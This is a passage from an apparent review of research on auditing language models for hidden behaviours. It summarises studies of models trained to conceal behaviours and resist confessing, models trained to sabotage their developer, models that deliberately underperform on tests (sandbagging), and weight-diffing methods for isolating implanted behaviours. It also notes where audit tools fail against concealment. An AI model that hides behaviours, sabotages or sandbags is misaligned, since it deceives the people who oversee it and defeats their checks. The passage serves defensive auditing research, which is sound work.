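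The training method mattered as much as the tools. If a model had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, having the model continue raw text revealed the behaviour more than 80% of the time. If it had learned from example conversations and was then trained not to confess, using the stronger of two methods, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Results from other audits are also mixed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and raised no false alarms about two harmless ones. But the three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately did badly on tests. In one model, a feature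 for acknowledging possibly incorrect information was unusually active during the tests. The researchers noticed this only after they knew which models were underperforming, and they disagreed about how much sparse autoencoders would have helped beforehand.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also uses the idea of low rank. It subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of differences, to isolate the behaviour that fine-tuning added. This makes sense when someone has implanted one behaviour through brief training. A trait that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread over many directions, and there might be no clean earlier version of the model to subtract. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly warn that their own 56 models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arose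 by accident.
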